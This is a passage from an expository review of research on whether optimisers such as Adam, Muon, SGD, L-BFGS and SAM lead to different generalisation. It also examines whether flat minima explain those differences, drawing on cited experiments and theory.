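Discarding information helps here because the minimum-norm solution uses the full data badly near the threshold. For $p=50$, sketching only increases the error. A penalty on the squared size of the coefficients works better than sketching near the peak, because it controls the noise without discarding data. At $p=110$, the best penalty reduces the error to about $3.1s^2$. Sketching's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation, since the solver has fewer equations to handle.

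## Whether faster optimisers still generalise worse after tuning

A good optimiser can look poor if its settings, especially the learning rate, are badly chosen. Early experiments found that large batches and adaptive methods such as Adam generalised worse than SGD with small batches. Most of this difference disappeared when later researchers tuned the large-batch and adaptive methods more carefully. Newer experiments on Muon seem at first to contradict one another.

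### Large batches

Large batches speed up training because parallel hardware can process all the examples in a batch at once. Keskar and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, reported that large batches also make networks generalise worse. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. For each network, both batch sizes fitted the training data about equally well, but the larger one gave lower test accuracy. For a deep convolutional network, large batches lowered test accuracy from 89.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.1% to 57.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Test accuracy levelled off during training and did not then fall, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

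Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass over the data. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes about 195 steps with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the gap to this shortage of steps. Their residual network reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 86.1% with batches of 4,096. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size increased the large-batch accuracy to 89.3%, and computing the network's normalisation statistics on small groups of examples increased it to 90.5%. Training for as many steps as in the small-batch run brought it to 93.1%, but this took 32 times as many passes over the data.

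In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal and colleagues (2017) closed the gap without extra passes by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. If the weights barely change over $k$ small steps, those steps add up to roughly one step on the combined batch with $k$ times the learning rate. The approximation fails early in training, when the weights change quickly, so they increased the learning rate gradually over the first five passes. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error of 23.60% with batches of 256 and 23.74% with batches of 8,192. Without the gradual increase, the error with batches of 8,192 was 24.84%. With much larger batches, the error rose even with the gradual increase.

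For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue and colleagues (2019) trained about 168,000 models, tuning the learning rate and other settings separately for each batch size rather than relying on such rules. With this tuning, they found no evidence that larger batches worsen performance on new data. Neither the proportional nor the square-root rule worked on all their tasks. Beyond a certain batch size, which varied widely between tasks, a larger batch no longer reduced the number of steps needed. A comparison with a fixed number of passes over the data therefore favours small batches, while one with a fixed number of steps favours large ones.

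In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary SGD with full-batch training, which uses the whole training set in every step. Their ResNet-18 reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SGD, which took about 117,000 steps. Full-batch training reached 75.4% in 300 steps and 87.4% in 3,000. Limiting the length of the gradient raised the 3,000-step result to 93.9%. Also penalising the squared length of the gradients of small groups of examples raised it to 95.7%, matching SGD.

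Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation, at least on this task. But the penalty is designed to imitate an effect of SGD with small batches, so the experiment doesn't show that implicit bias is unimportant. Pascanu and colleagues cite a finding that penalties which ignore the gradient can't easily replace the optimiser's regularising effect, and this penalty uses the gradient. The original large-batch gap is now mostly of historical interest as evidence that faster optimisers generalise worse.

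### The case against adaptive methods

Ashia Wilson and colleagues (2017) made the best-known case against adaptive optimisers in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. It begins with a linear classification problem on which these methods fail completely. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 60 with the label $+1$ and 40 with the label $-1$. Each example has the following inputs:

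- The first input equals the label.
- The second and third inputs are always 1.
- An example labelled $+1$ has one further input that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. An example labelled $-1$ has five such private inputs.

A good classifier would use only the first input. Sign descent, the simplified relative of Adam, starts from zero and changes every weight by the same amount. The first three weights increase, the second and third because positive labels outnumber negative ones. Each private weight moves towards its own example's label. When all the weights have size $c$, the output is $c+2c+c=4c$ for a positive example and $-c+2c-5c=-4c$ for a negative one, so the fit is perfect at $c=1/4$.

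A new example has private inputs that never occurred in training, so the weights on those inputs are still zero. The classifier trained by sign descent outputs $0.75$ for a new positive example and $0.25$ for a new negative one, so it classifies every new example as positive. Under gradient descent, the first weight receives much larger updates because all 100 examples contribute to its gradient. The first weight reaches about 0.97 and the second and third reach about 0.01, which gives outputs of $0.99$ for a new positive example and $-0.94$ for a new negative one. Wilson and colleagues proved that full-batch versions of Adam and two related methods fail in the same way as sign descent.

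The example proves that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common. The theory of preconditioning shows that the adaptive method does better on some other linear problems. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that mini-batch Adam behaves fundamentally differently from full-batch Adam, even with a vanishingly small learning rate, so a calculation for full-batch Adam may not apply to Adam as practitioners use it.

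Wilson and colleagues also compared the methods on one image task and three language tasks, tuning the initial learning rate and its decay for each method. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65% and the best adaptive method 9.60%. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) cites their work as evidence against the belief that adaptive methods need less tuning than SGD.

### Weight decay and the tuning protocol

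Adam has more settings than Wilson and colleagues tuned. It keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is normally a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

This division interferes with the common L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. In SGD, the penalty adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, which shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. Adam also divides this term, so a weight whose gradients are typically of size 1 shrinks 100 times more slowly than one whose gradients are typically of size 0.01. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) therefore proposed AdamW, which keeps the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks all weights by the same fraction.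 AdamW has since become a standard baseline. In *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that AdamW generalises better than Adam but consider the improvement limited.

Choi and colleagues (2019) focused on Adam's $\epsilon$ in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt v$, Adam's step is approximately $-(\eta/\epsilon)m$, which is a step of SGD with momentum. Adam with the best possible settings therefore can't do worse than SGD with momentum. Choi and colleagues repeated Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison and found that SGD did better when they tuned few settings, but the difference disappeared when they tuned all of them, including $\epsilon$.

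The ranking of the two optimisers thus depended on the tuning protocol, but this doesn't prove that Adam's rescaling is harmless. If the best $\epsilon$ is large, tuned Adam is close to SGD, so the experiment has in effect compared SGD with itself.

### Recent comparisons of Adam and SGD

Adam doesn't always train faster than SGD. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers at each batch size, on text, images, genomes and molecules, and compared their training loss after a fixed number of examples. In most cases SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a set of about 13 million images, SGD was still ahead with batches of 65,536. For one network on the human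 genome, Adam was ahead even with a batch size of one.

They also changed the ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers (networks that use attention layers to combine information from different parts of the input). The table shows the training loss after one pass over ImageNet-21K with batches of 1,024.

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD's loss relative to Adam's |
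|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | 13.0% lower |
| with a different normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 | 7.3% lower |
| and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | 0.5% higher |
| and convolutions that keep channels separate | 6.071 | 6.791 | 11.9% higher |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | 15.5% higher |

Details of the training recipe had a similar effect. An earlier study had found a large advantage for Adam when training a vision transformer on images with very unequal class sizes. That advantage shrank by about 93% with a more recent version of the network and gradient-norm clipping.

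These figures measure optimisation and on their own are little evidence about generalisation, but they weaken the older debate's assumption that Adam is a fast optimiser and SGD a slow one. The difference in training loss also shrinks when a network can fit its data and trains for many passes. A small language model trained on the same text 80 times reached a loss near zero with either optimiser, though more slowly with SGD.

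Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested performance on unfamiliar data. They trained two networks on ImageNet with each of AdamW, SGD and Muon, using the same number of passes for each optimiser. They searched for each optimiser's learning rate separately and chose the settings by validation accuracy. They tested each trained network on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. They also froze the network, trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of four other image tasks, and measured the accuracy. The figures are percentages, and those for new tasks are averages over the four.

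| Network and test | AdamW | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-18, new tasks | 73.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| ViT-S, corrupted images | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| ViT-S, new tasks | 74.1 | 72.4 | 75.0 |

SGD does better than AdamW on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but worse on ViT-S, a small vision transformer. This roughly agrees with older benchmarks that Zhang, Islamov and colleagues review, in which tuned SGD often did better on convolutional image classifiers, while tuned relatives of Adam did better on translation and speech recognition.

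The ResNet-18 comparison may still be unfair to AdamW, because all three optimisers used the same weight-decay coefficient, $10^{-4}$. With both AdamW and SGD, each step shrank the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times this coefficient. If SGD's best learning rate was 0.1 and AdamW's was 0.001, for example, SGD shrank the weights 100 times as much per step. Part of SGD's lead could therefore come from stronger regularisation. For ViT-S, the researchers tuned the coefficient together with the learning rate.

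Some researchers still find a general advantage for SGD. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) reports that SGD generalises better than Adam when both have their best settings, particularly on noisy data. Shi and colleagues also assume that Adam generalises poorly. They propose an optimiser that starts by multiplying the update by $\sqrt v$, where Adam divides by it, and gradually changes into Adam. However, they found that an older remedy, switching from Adam to SGD during training, often did worse than Adam alone. If SGD reliably improved generalisation, the switch should have helped more often.

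The evidence now supports a preference for SGD on some convolutional networks much better than a general rule that adaptive methods generalise worse.

### Muon and the bias towards simple solutions

Dragutinović and colleagues give a reason to expect Muon to generalise worse even when it is well tuned. They trace its speed to its behaviour near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Gradient descent slows near them because its steps shrink with the gradient, whereas Muon's steps stay large.

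The effect is easiest to see in a network of two linear layers that starts from very small weights. If its inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the network learns the principal components of the relationship between inputs and outputs independently of one another. Let $s$ be the strength of a component in the data and $\sigma$ the strength that the network has learned. Under gradient descent with tiny steps,

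$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma),$$

while a simplified Muon gives $\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,s)$. Suppose there are two components, with $s=4$ and $s=1$, and that $\sigma$ starts at $10^{-6}$. Gradient descent has learned half of the stronger component at time 1.9, when the weaker one is still below 0.0001, and it takes until time 6.9 to learn half of the weaker one. Simplified Muon increases both at the same rate and finishes the weaker one first. (The time units of the two methods aren't comparable.)

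Gradient descent therefore passes through a series of simpler solutions, each with one more component than the last, which Dragutinović and colleagues compare to a curriculum. They prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention with several "heads", units that process the input in parallel. Gradient descent trains one head at a time, while simplified Muon trains them all together.

To see whether this matters for a less simplified network, they trained a small transformer to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ and $-3$, and they tested the network on a step of $-2$. With SGD, it did almost as well on the unseen step as on the step of 2. With Muon, it did poorly on the unseen step, and neither increasing weight decay nor introducing the steps gradually helped.

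However, SGD's advantage disappeared when cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, replaced squared loss. It also disappeared when the model had layer normalisation, the fully connected layers that transformers normally contain, or smaller heads. Practical transformers usually have all of these features. Adam and AdamW also failed the original task, so the task doesn't distinguish Muon from the optimiser it most often replaces.

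### Whether the Muon results conflict

In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, Muon had the highest average on both networks and both kinds of test. Its lead over SGD was large on ViT-S. With ResNet-18 on corrupted images, the lead was only 0.3 percentage points, and SGD was slightly better on two of the four groups of corruptions. Muon also beat Adam on language models, both on text with typing errors and after further training on instructions.

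These findings need not contradict those of Dragutinović and colleagues, because the two groups tested different things. Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compared Muon with SGD, on small artificial tasks which require a network to learn a rule that carries over to withheld combinations. Ruan and colleagues mainly compared Muon with Adam, on ordinary images and text. They tested whether a network tolerates damaged inputs and whether its features are useful for other tasks. A network could do well on both tests without learning the rule behind a cycle of numbers.

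Both groups also explain their results by the same property of Muon, that it learns weak and strong directions more evenly. Ruan and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose classes fall into groups, as dog breeds and cat breeds do. Each input has a part of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a part of strength $b$ that belongs to its class, with $b\ge a$ and $n$ classes per group. Training separates the groups from one another and also the classes within each group. They calculate the ratio of the first kind of separation to the second:

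$$\text{Muon: }\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \text{Adam: }1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With $a=b$ and $n=100$, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. At the same training loss, a smaller ratio gives a larger margin between the correct class and its closest competitor. Gradient descent also has a larger ratio than Muon until the loss becomes extremely small. These results are for simplified optimisers without momentum and for large numbers of groups and classes.

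Learning weak directions early helps in this problem because they contain information that the classifier needs to tell similar classes apart. But in the tasks of Dragutinović and colleagues, learning many directions at once hurts because the solution that works on unseen cases uses only a few. In their experiment with a misleading pixel, the better optimiser likewise depended on how bright the pixel was. Adam was also worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

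Dragutinović and colleagues treat a high effective rank as a sign of memorisation, whereas Ruan and colleagues treat it as a sign of rich features. In the ViT-S, the average effective rank of the hidden layers was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with AdamW. That order doesn't match performance, since SGD did worse than AdamW on corrupted images and on new tasks.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) provides some evidence of memorisation outside artificial tasks. A language model trained with Muon on partly corrupted text memorised more of the corrupted data and less of the clean data than one trained with AdamW or SGD. It also began to memorise the corrupted data earlier. This supports the concern about Muon more directly than the cycle task does, because training data normally contains noisy text.

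Other work suggests that Muon's speed depends on the kind of network. Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Muon Wins*, found that Muon and SGD with momentum had almost the same final performance on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, although Muon was far ahead on language models. Their explanation is that gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions in language models but spread almost evenly in the convolutional network. Their theory can't fully account for the similar results on CIFAR-10, because it predicts a large worst-case advantage for Muon even when the noise is spread evenly. It also measures smoothness and progress in a way that suits Muon, whereas under the usual assumptions SGD already achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

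On convolutional image classifiers, Muon seems to offer little gain over well-tuned SGD in final performance or robustness, and no clear loss. On vision transformers, it did better than SGD on every measure of robustness and transfer that Ruan and colleagues report. Losing the simplicity bias can make Muon generalise worse, but the cases found so far are mostly artificial.

Accuracy on a single task can also hide differences between optimisers, such as Shampoo's advantage in remembering earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues found the same advantage over Adam when a network learned one pair of handwritten digits after another, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't remove it. Adam also produced more similar internal representations of different digits. They argue that such effects matter most for large models that are already trained, because researchers can still change the optimiser but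 not the architecture.

### L-BFGS and the stopping point

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a powerful optimiser that overfits. It compares SGD with L-BFGS, which approximates Newton's method by estimating curvature from its most recent steps and gradients. L-BFGS also searches for the best step size at each step. Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on MNIST, started each optimiser from 75 random points and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

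L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD on all four networks. On three of them, its test loss fell and then rose sharply. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. When Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two optimisers had similar test losses.

L-BFGS needs to stop earlier, but it doesn't generalise worse if it does. This fits the stability bounds for accelerated gradient descent, where acceleration also makes the stopping time matter more without worsening the best result.

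The experiment can't show that curvature information causes the overfitting. L-BFGS used all 50,000 training images at every step and SGD used 64, so the optimisers differed in batch size as well. SGD also never reached the low training losses at which L-BFGS overfitted, so we don't know whether it would have overfitted there too.

### What a fair test must hold equal

A fair test has to control the tuning budget, the regularisation, the training loss and the stopping point. Recent experiments have controlled some of these, but none in the table compared the optimisers at equal training loss.

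| Experiment | Tuning | Regularisation | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Islamov and colleagues | Learning rate and momentum | No weight decay in the main runs | After a fixed number of examples |
| Ruan and colleagues, images | Learning rate, plus weight decay for ViT-S | Same coefficient for every optimiser on ResNet-18 | After a fixed number of passes |
| Dragutinović and colleagues, misleading pixel | Learning rate | Weight decay of 0.1 for the weights that Muon trains | At peak accuracy on test images without the pixel |
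| Yu and Morozov | Automatic step size for L-BFGS | Early stopping | At the lowest test loss |

Giving two optimisers the same number of trials does not tune them equally if one has two settings and the other has four, because the trials cover the first one's possible values much more densely. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues addressed this by setting Adam's two averaging parameters equal, which left each optimiser with one learning rate and one momentum setting. This restriction made Adam perform worse at very small batch sizes. An optimiser will also look worse than it is if its best learning rate lies outside the range searched.

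Regularisation needs separate tuning for each optimiser, since the same coefficient can have very different effects under different optimisers. Researchers should choose the stopping point using a validation set that is separate from the test data. If they choose it using the test data, the reported accuracy will be too high, especially for optimisers whose test accuracy fluctuates more.

Whether to match the training loss depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing an optimiser wants the best result for a given amount of computation, so the training losses can differ. To test whether an optimiser tends to find solutions that generalise worse, researchers have to compare solutions that fit the training data equally well. Ruan and colleagues do this in their theory, but in their experiments they match the number of passes through the training data. They also measure robustness as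 accuracy on corrupted images, so an optimiser can score higher just because its network is more accurate on all images.

Comparing optimisers at equal loss isn't quite enough for classifiers, because the loss depends partly on the scale of the weights. Researchers should also compare training accuracy and margins, adjusting the margins for that scale. A useful next experiment would give L-BFGS and SGD the same batches and run SGD until it reaches the same low training loss as L-BFGS. If SGD's test loss then rose as sharply, the overfitting would come from fitting the training data too closely, not from the choice of optimiser.

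## Whether flat minima explain the difference

If two optimisers reach the same training loss but different test errors, their solutions must differ in some other way. The most popular explanation is that they differ in flatness, which is how little the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. On this account, fast optimisers find sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply, and sharp minima generalise badly.

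### The case for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that flat minima correspond to simple networks. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves by 0.1, we can store that weight 100 times less precisely than one that has to stay within 0.001, which saves about 6.6 bits. Networks with short descriptions tend to generalise well. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that they also wanted a minimum to be equally flat in each parameter, because flatness alone doesn't ensure a short description. The link between flatness and generalisation became prominent when Keskar and colleagues found that large batches led to both sharper minima and lower test accuracy.

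Two definitions of sharpness are common. One is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $L$. The other is the worst increase in loss within a small ball around the parameters $\theta$,

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta),$$

which near a minimum is about $\rho^2\lambda_{\max}/2$. Some researchers use the trace of the Hessian instead, which reflects the average increase for random changes.

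The optimiser could plausibly affect sharpness. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent can't settle there. With a learning rate of 0.1, this rules out minima with an eigenvalue above 20. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), full-batch gradient descent drives sharpness up to this limit, whereas the noise in SGD typically keeps it lower.

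A preconditioner $P$ replaces $H$ with $PH$ in this calculation. For Newton's method, $PH$ is the identity, so every minimum with an invertible Hessian is stable for any $\eta$ below 2, however sharp it is. Second-order methods therefore lack gradient descent's pressure towards flat minima.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that we can change the sharpness of a ReLU network without changing what it computes. Take a network with a single neuron, $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, and one training example with input 1 and correct output 1. With $w=a=1$ it fits the example perfectly. If we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10, the network computes the same function, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With the loss $\frac12(f-1)^2$, the Hessian at either setting is

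$$H=\begin{pmatrix}a^2 & aw\\ aw & w^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_{\max}=a^2+w^2.$$

The largest eigenvalue rises from 2 to about 100. The worst increase in loss within a distance of 0.1 rises from 0.011 to 0.5, because a change of 0.1 can now set the second weight to zero, which makes the network's output zero.

The same happens in larger networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by 100 and multiplies the second's by 100. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because we can keep rescaling without raising the loss, so the region has infinite volume for every minimum, however well it generalises.

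This refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly. It doesn't show that training ends at such lopsided settings, or that rescaling can make a bad minimum flat. Rescaling can sharpen a minimum without limit, but there is a limit to how much it can flatten one. In the example, a perfect fit requires $aw=1$, so $a^2+w^2$ can't fall below 2.

### Measures that ignore scale

One reply is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. It lets each weight change in proportion to its size. If the two weights in the example change by fractions $u$ and $v$, the output becomes $(1+u)(1+v)$ whether or not the weights have been rescaled, so adaptive sharpness stays the same. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures a change in the parameters by its effect on the predictions.

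Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point, then connects the optimiser to generalisation in three steps. The first concerns SGD with batch size $B$ near an exact fit under squared loss. If small displacements don't grow on average from one step to the next, the trace of the Hessian is at most

$$\frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

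With a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is 640 for batches of 32 and about 41,000 for batches of 2,048. Goyal and colleagues closed most of the large-batch gap by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which keeps the limit unchanged.

The second step uses the fact that the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. If small changes to $W_1$ hardly affect the output, neither do small changes to $x$, so a flat minimum gives a function that is smooth around the training inputs. The third step is that such a function predicts well on new inputs close enough to the training inputs.

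That last condition is hard to meet when the input has many dimensions. The first step also gives only an upper limit, so large batches allow sharp minima but don't necessarily lead to them.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, tries to achieve a low training loss and a flat minimum with one optimiser. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a bound on the expected loss. It adds the worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the parameters to a term that grows with $\|\theta\|^2/\rho^2$. SAM approximately minimises that worst loss, together with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Each update has four steps:

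1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a mini-batch at the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Move uphill to $\theta+\rho\,g/\|g\|$, which is roughly the worst point in the ball.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ on the same mini-batch at that point.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it by $-\eta g'$.

For small $\rho$, $g'$ is approximately the gradient of $L+\rho\|\nabla L\|$. SAM therefore penalises the length of the gradient, much like the penalty that let full-batch training match SGD on CIFAR-10.

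Test errors on ImageNet, in per cent, show clear gains:

| Passes over the data | ResNet-50, SAM | ResNet-50, SGD | ResNet-152, SAM | ResNet-152, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| 200 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| 400 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 20.9 |

SAM computes two gradients per update, so each pass through the training data takes about twice as long. In the same training time, 100 passes of SAM did slightly worse than 200 of SGD on ResNet-50 but clearly better on ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though Foret and colleagues gave SGD twice as many passes. When they corrupted 40% of the training labels, a smaller residual network reached 93.4% test accuracy with SAM and 68.8% with SGD.

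SAM also found flatter minima, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 1 instead of 24 in one network. But it generalised better when it computed the uphill step from fewer examples at a time. Sharpness measured on small groups of examples also predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness on the whole training set. The bound that motivates SAM concerns the whole training set, so it doesn't explain either result.

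### Whether the flattest solutions generalise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the link between sharpness and generalisation on a task with 30 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, where the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples, using SAM with a batch size of one, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

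| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, given suitable training data | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Biases let the network memorise. Each training input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, so a neuron with a bias can respond only to that input. A network with one such neuron per example fits the data but outputs zero for nearly all of the billion possible inputs.

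The memorising network is also as flat as possible. For an exact fit, the trace is proportional to the average squared length of the output's gradient at the training inputs. For an input $x$ with label $y$, that squared length is at least $2\|x\||y|$ (counting the bias as an extra input of 1), the same lower limit as in the one-neuron example. The memorising network and a network with four active neurons that computes the true rule both reach this limit, so flatness can't be used to distinguish them. In the experiment with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse.

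The result with layer normalisation is more surprising. Some of the flattest solutions only memorise the training data there too, yet SAM found a flattest solution that generalised almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues conclude that some property of SAM other than finding flat minima must help it generalise.

Even convex problems can have flat minima that generalise poorly. Schliserman and colleagues constructed a smooth convex problem in which the training loss is zero throughout a ball around one minimum, yet the expected loss at that minimum stays above a constant. A sharp minimum of the same problem generalises optimally. They also proved that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum, and that its expected loss after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and radius $\rho$ can be of order $\eta^2\rho^2T$. If the learning rate is fixed, a radius of about $1/\sqrt T$ is enough to keep this loss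 from shrinking as $T$ grows. For 10,000 steps, that radius is 0.01 if we ignore constants. Plain gradient descent and SGD avoid this failure.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, object that both counterexamples depend on unusual data. The first needs every training input to be a corner of the region the inputs span, and the second needs a coordinate that is zero in every training example. They instead study normally distributed inputs, with as many examples as dimensions, and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. If a two-layer network fits such data with neurons that point in the wrong directions, rescaling can't make it nearly as flat as the flattest solution. For ReLU networks trained on $n$ examples, the trace remains larger than the flattest solution's by a factor of at least order $\sqrt n$, or about 100 for 10,000 examples.

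Vardhan and colleagues also prove that, when there is little label noise and the network can represent the target well, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small expected loss. The result also holds for networks with biases. It is the strongest recent theoretical support for the flat-minima explanation, but it covers only shallow networks and solutions close to the flattest. They accept that solutions of intermediate flatness may generalise badly.

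### Whether flatness predicts test error

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used adaptive sharpness to test two hypotheses about ordinary networks, and found support for neither. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and the weak one is only that the flattest networks generalise well.

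Among 56 vision transformers with ImageNet test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so in some comparisons the flatter networks did worse. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, errors on one set of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the rank correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any of the tests.

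To test whether sharpness matters only when a network fits its training data almost exactly, the researchers also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones generalised better. Across all the ResNets, however, the relationship was inconsistent, with a rank correlation of 0.30 in one comparison and $-0.36$ in another.

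Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate than with generalisation, and higher rates gave flatter minima. A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch. But when researchers adapted CLIP, a model already trained on images and text, to ImageNet, higher learning rates damaged useful features. The flatter models did worse on drawings and other unfamiliar kinds of image.

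The right definition of sharpness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients $\beta_i$ are products of two trainable weights. A suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients $(2,0,0)$ are therefore flatter than $(1,1,1)$ on average but sharper in the worst case. The average-case measure suits targets that depend on few inputs, while the worst-case measure suits targets that depend on many.

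### How the amount of data changes flatness

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared minima found by training on different amounts of data. One of their networks reached 97.7% test accuracy after training on all 60,000 MNIST images and 67.5% after training on 60. They measured both kinds of solution on the training loss for the 60 images alone, using the volume of the low-loss region that straight lines from the solution can reach. Both fit the 60 images, but the solutions from the full dataset, which generalised far better, had much smaller volumes and so were sharper.

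The volume hypothesis helps explain why training on 60 images doesn't find the minima that generalise well. As Fan and colleagues add data, nearly all minima shrink, but the poor ones shrink faster, so the good ones become relatively larger. For the MNIST network, the longest distance from a trained solution to the edge of its low-loss region fell roughly as the number of examples to the power $-0.18$. A thousand times as much data therefore reduced that distance to about 28% of its original value. Volume scales as distance to the power of the number of parameters, so it falls by a vastly larger factor.

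Their volume estimates depend heavily on the longest of 500 random directions, a weakness that Scherlis and Belrose had identified. For MNIST, however, the average and shortest distances mostly gave the same ranking. In two small tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training sometimes found a solution that was not the largest.

Sharpness is still usually a bad sign when the training set is fixed. Adding as little as 3% of wrongly labelled examples led to minima with noticeably smaller volumes, and these generalised worse. With the correct data alone, both SAM and smaller batches produced larger volumes and better test accuracy. The sharp minima that generalised well came from training on extra data, which isn't available when training is limited to 60 images. These results refute the general claim that flatter minima are better, but not the narrower claim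 that flatter minima tend to be better among those that different optimisers find from the same data.

### Cause, correlate or by-product

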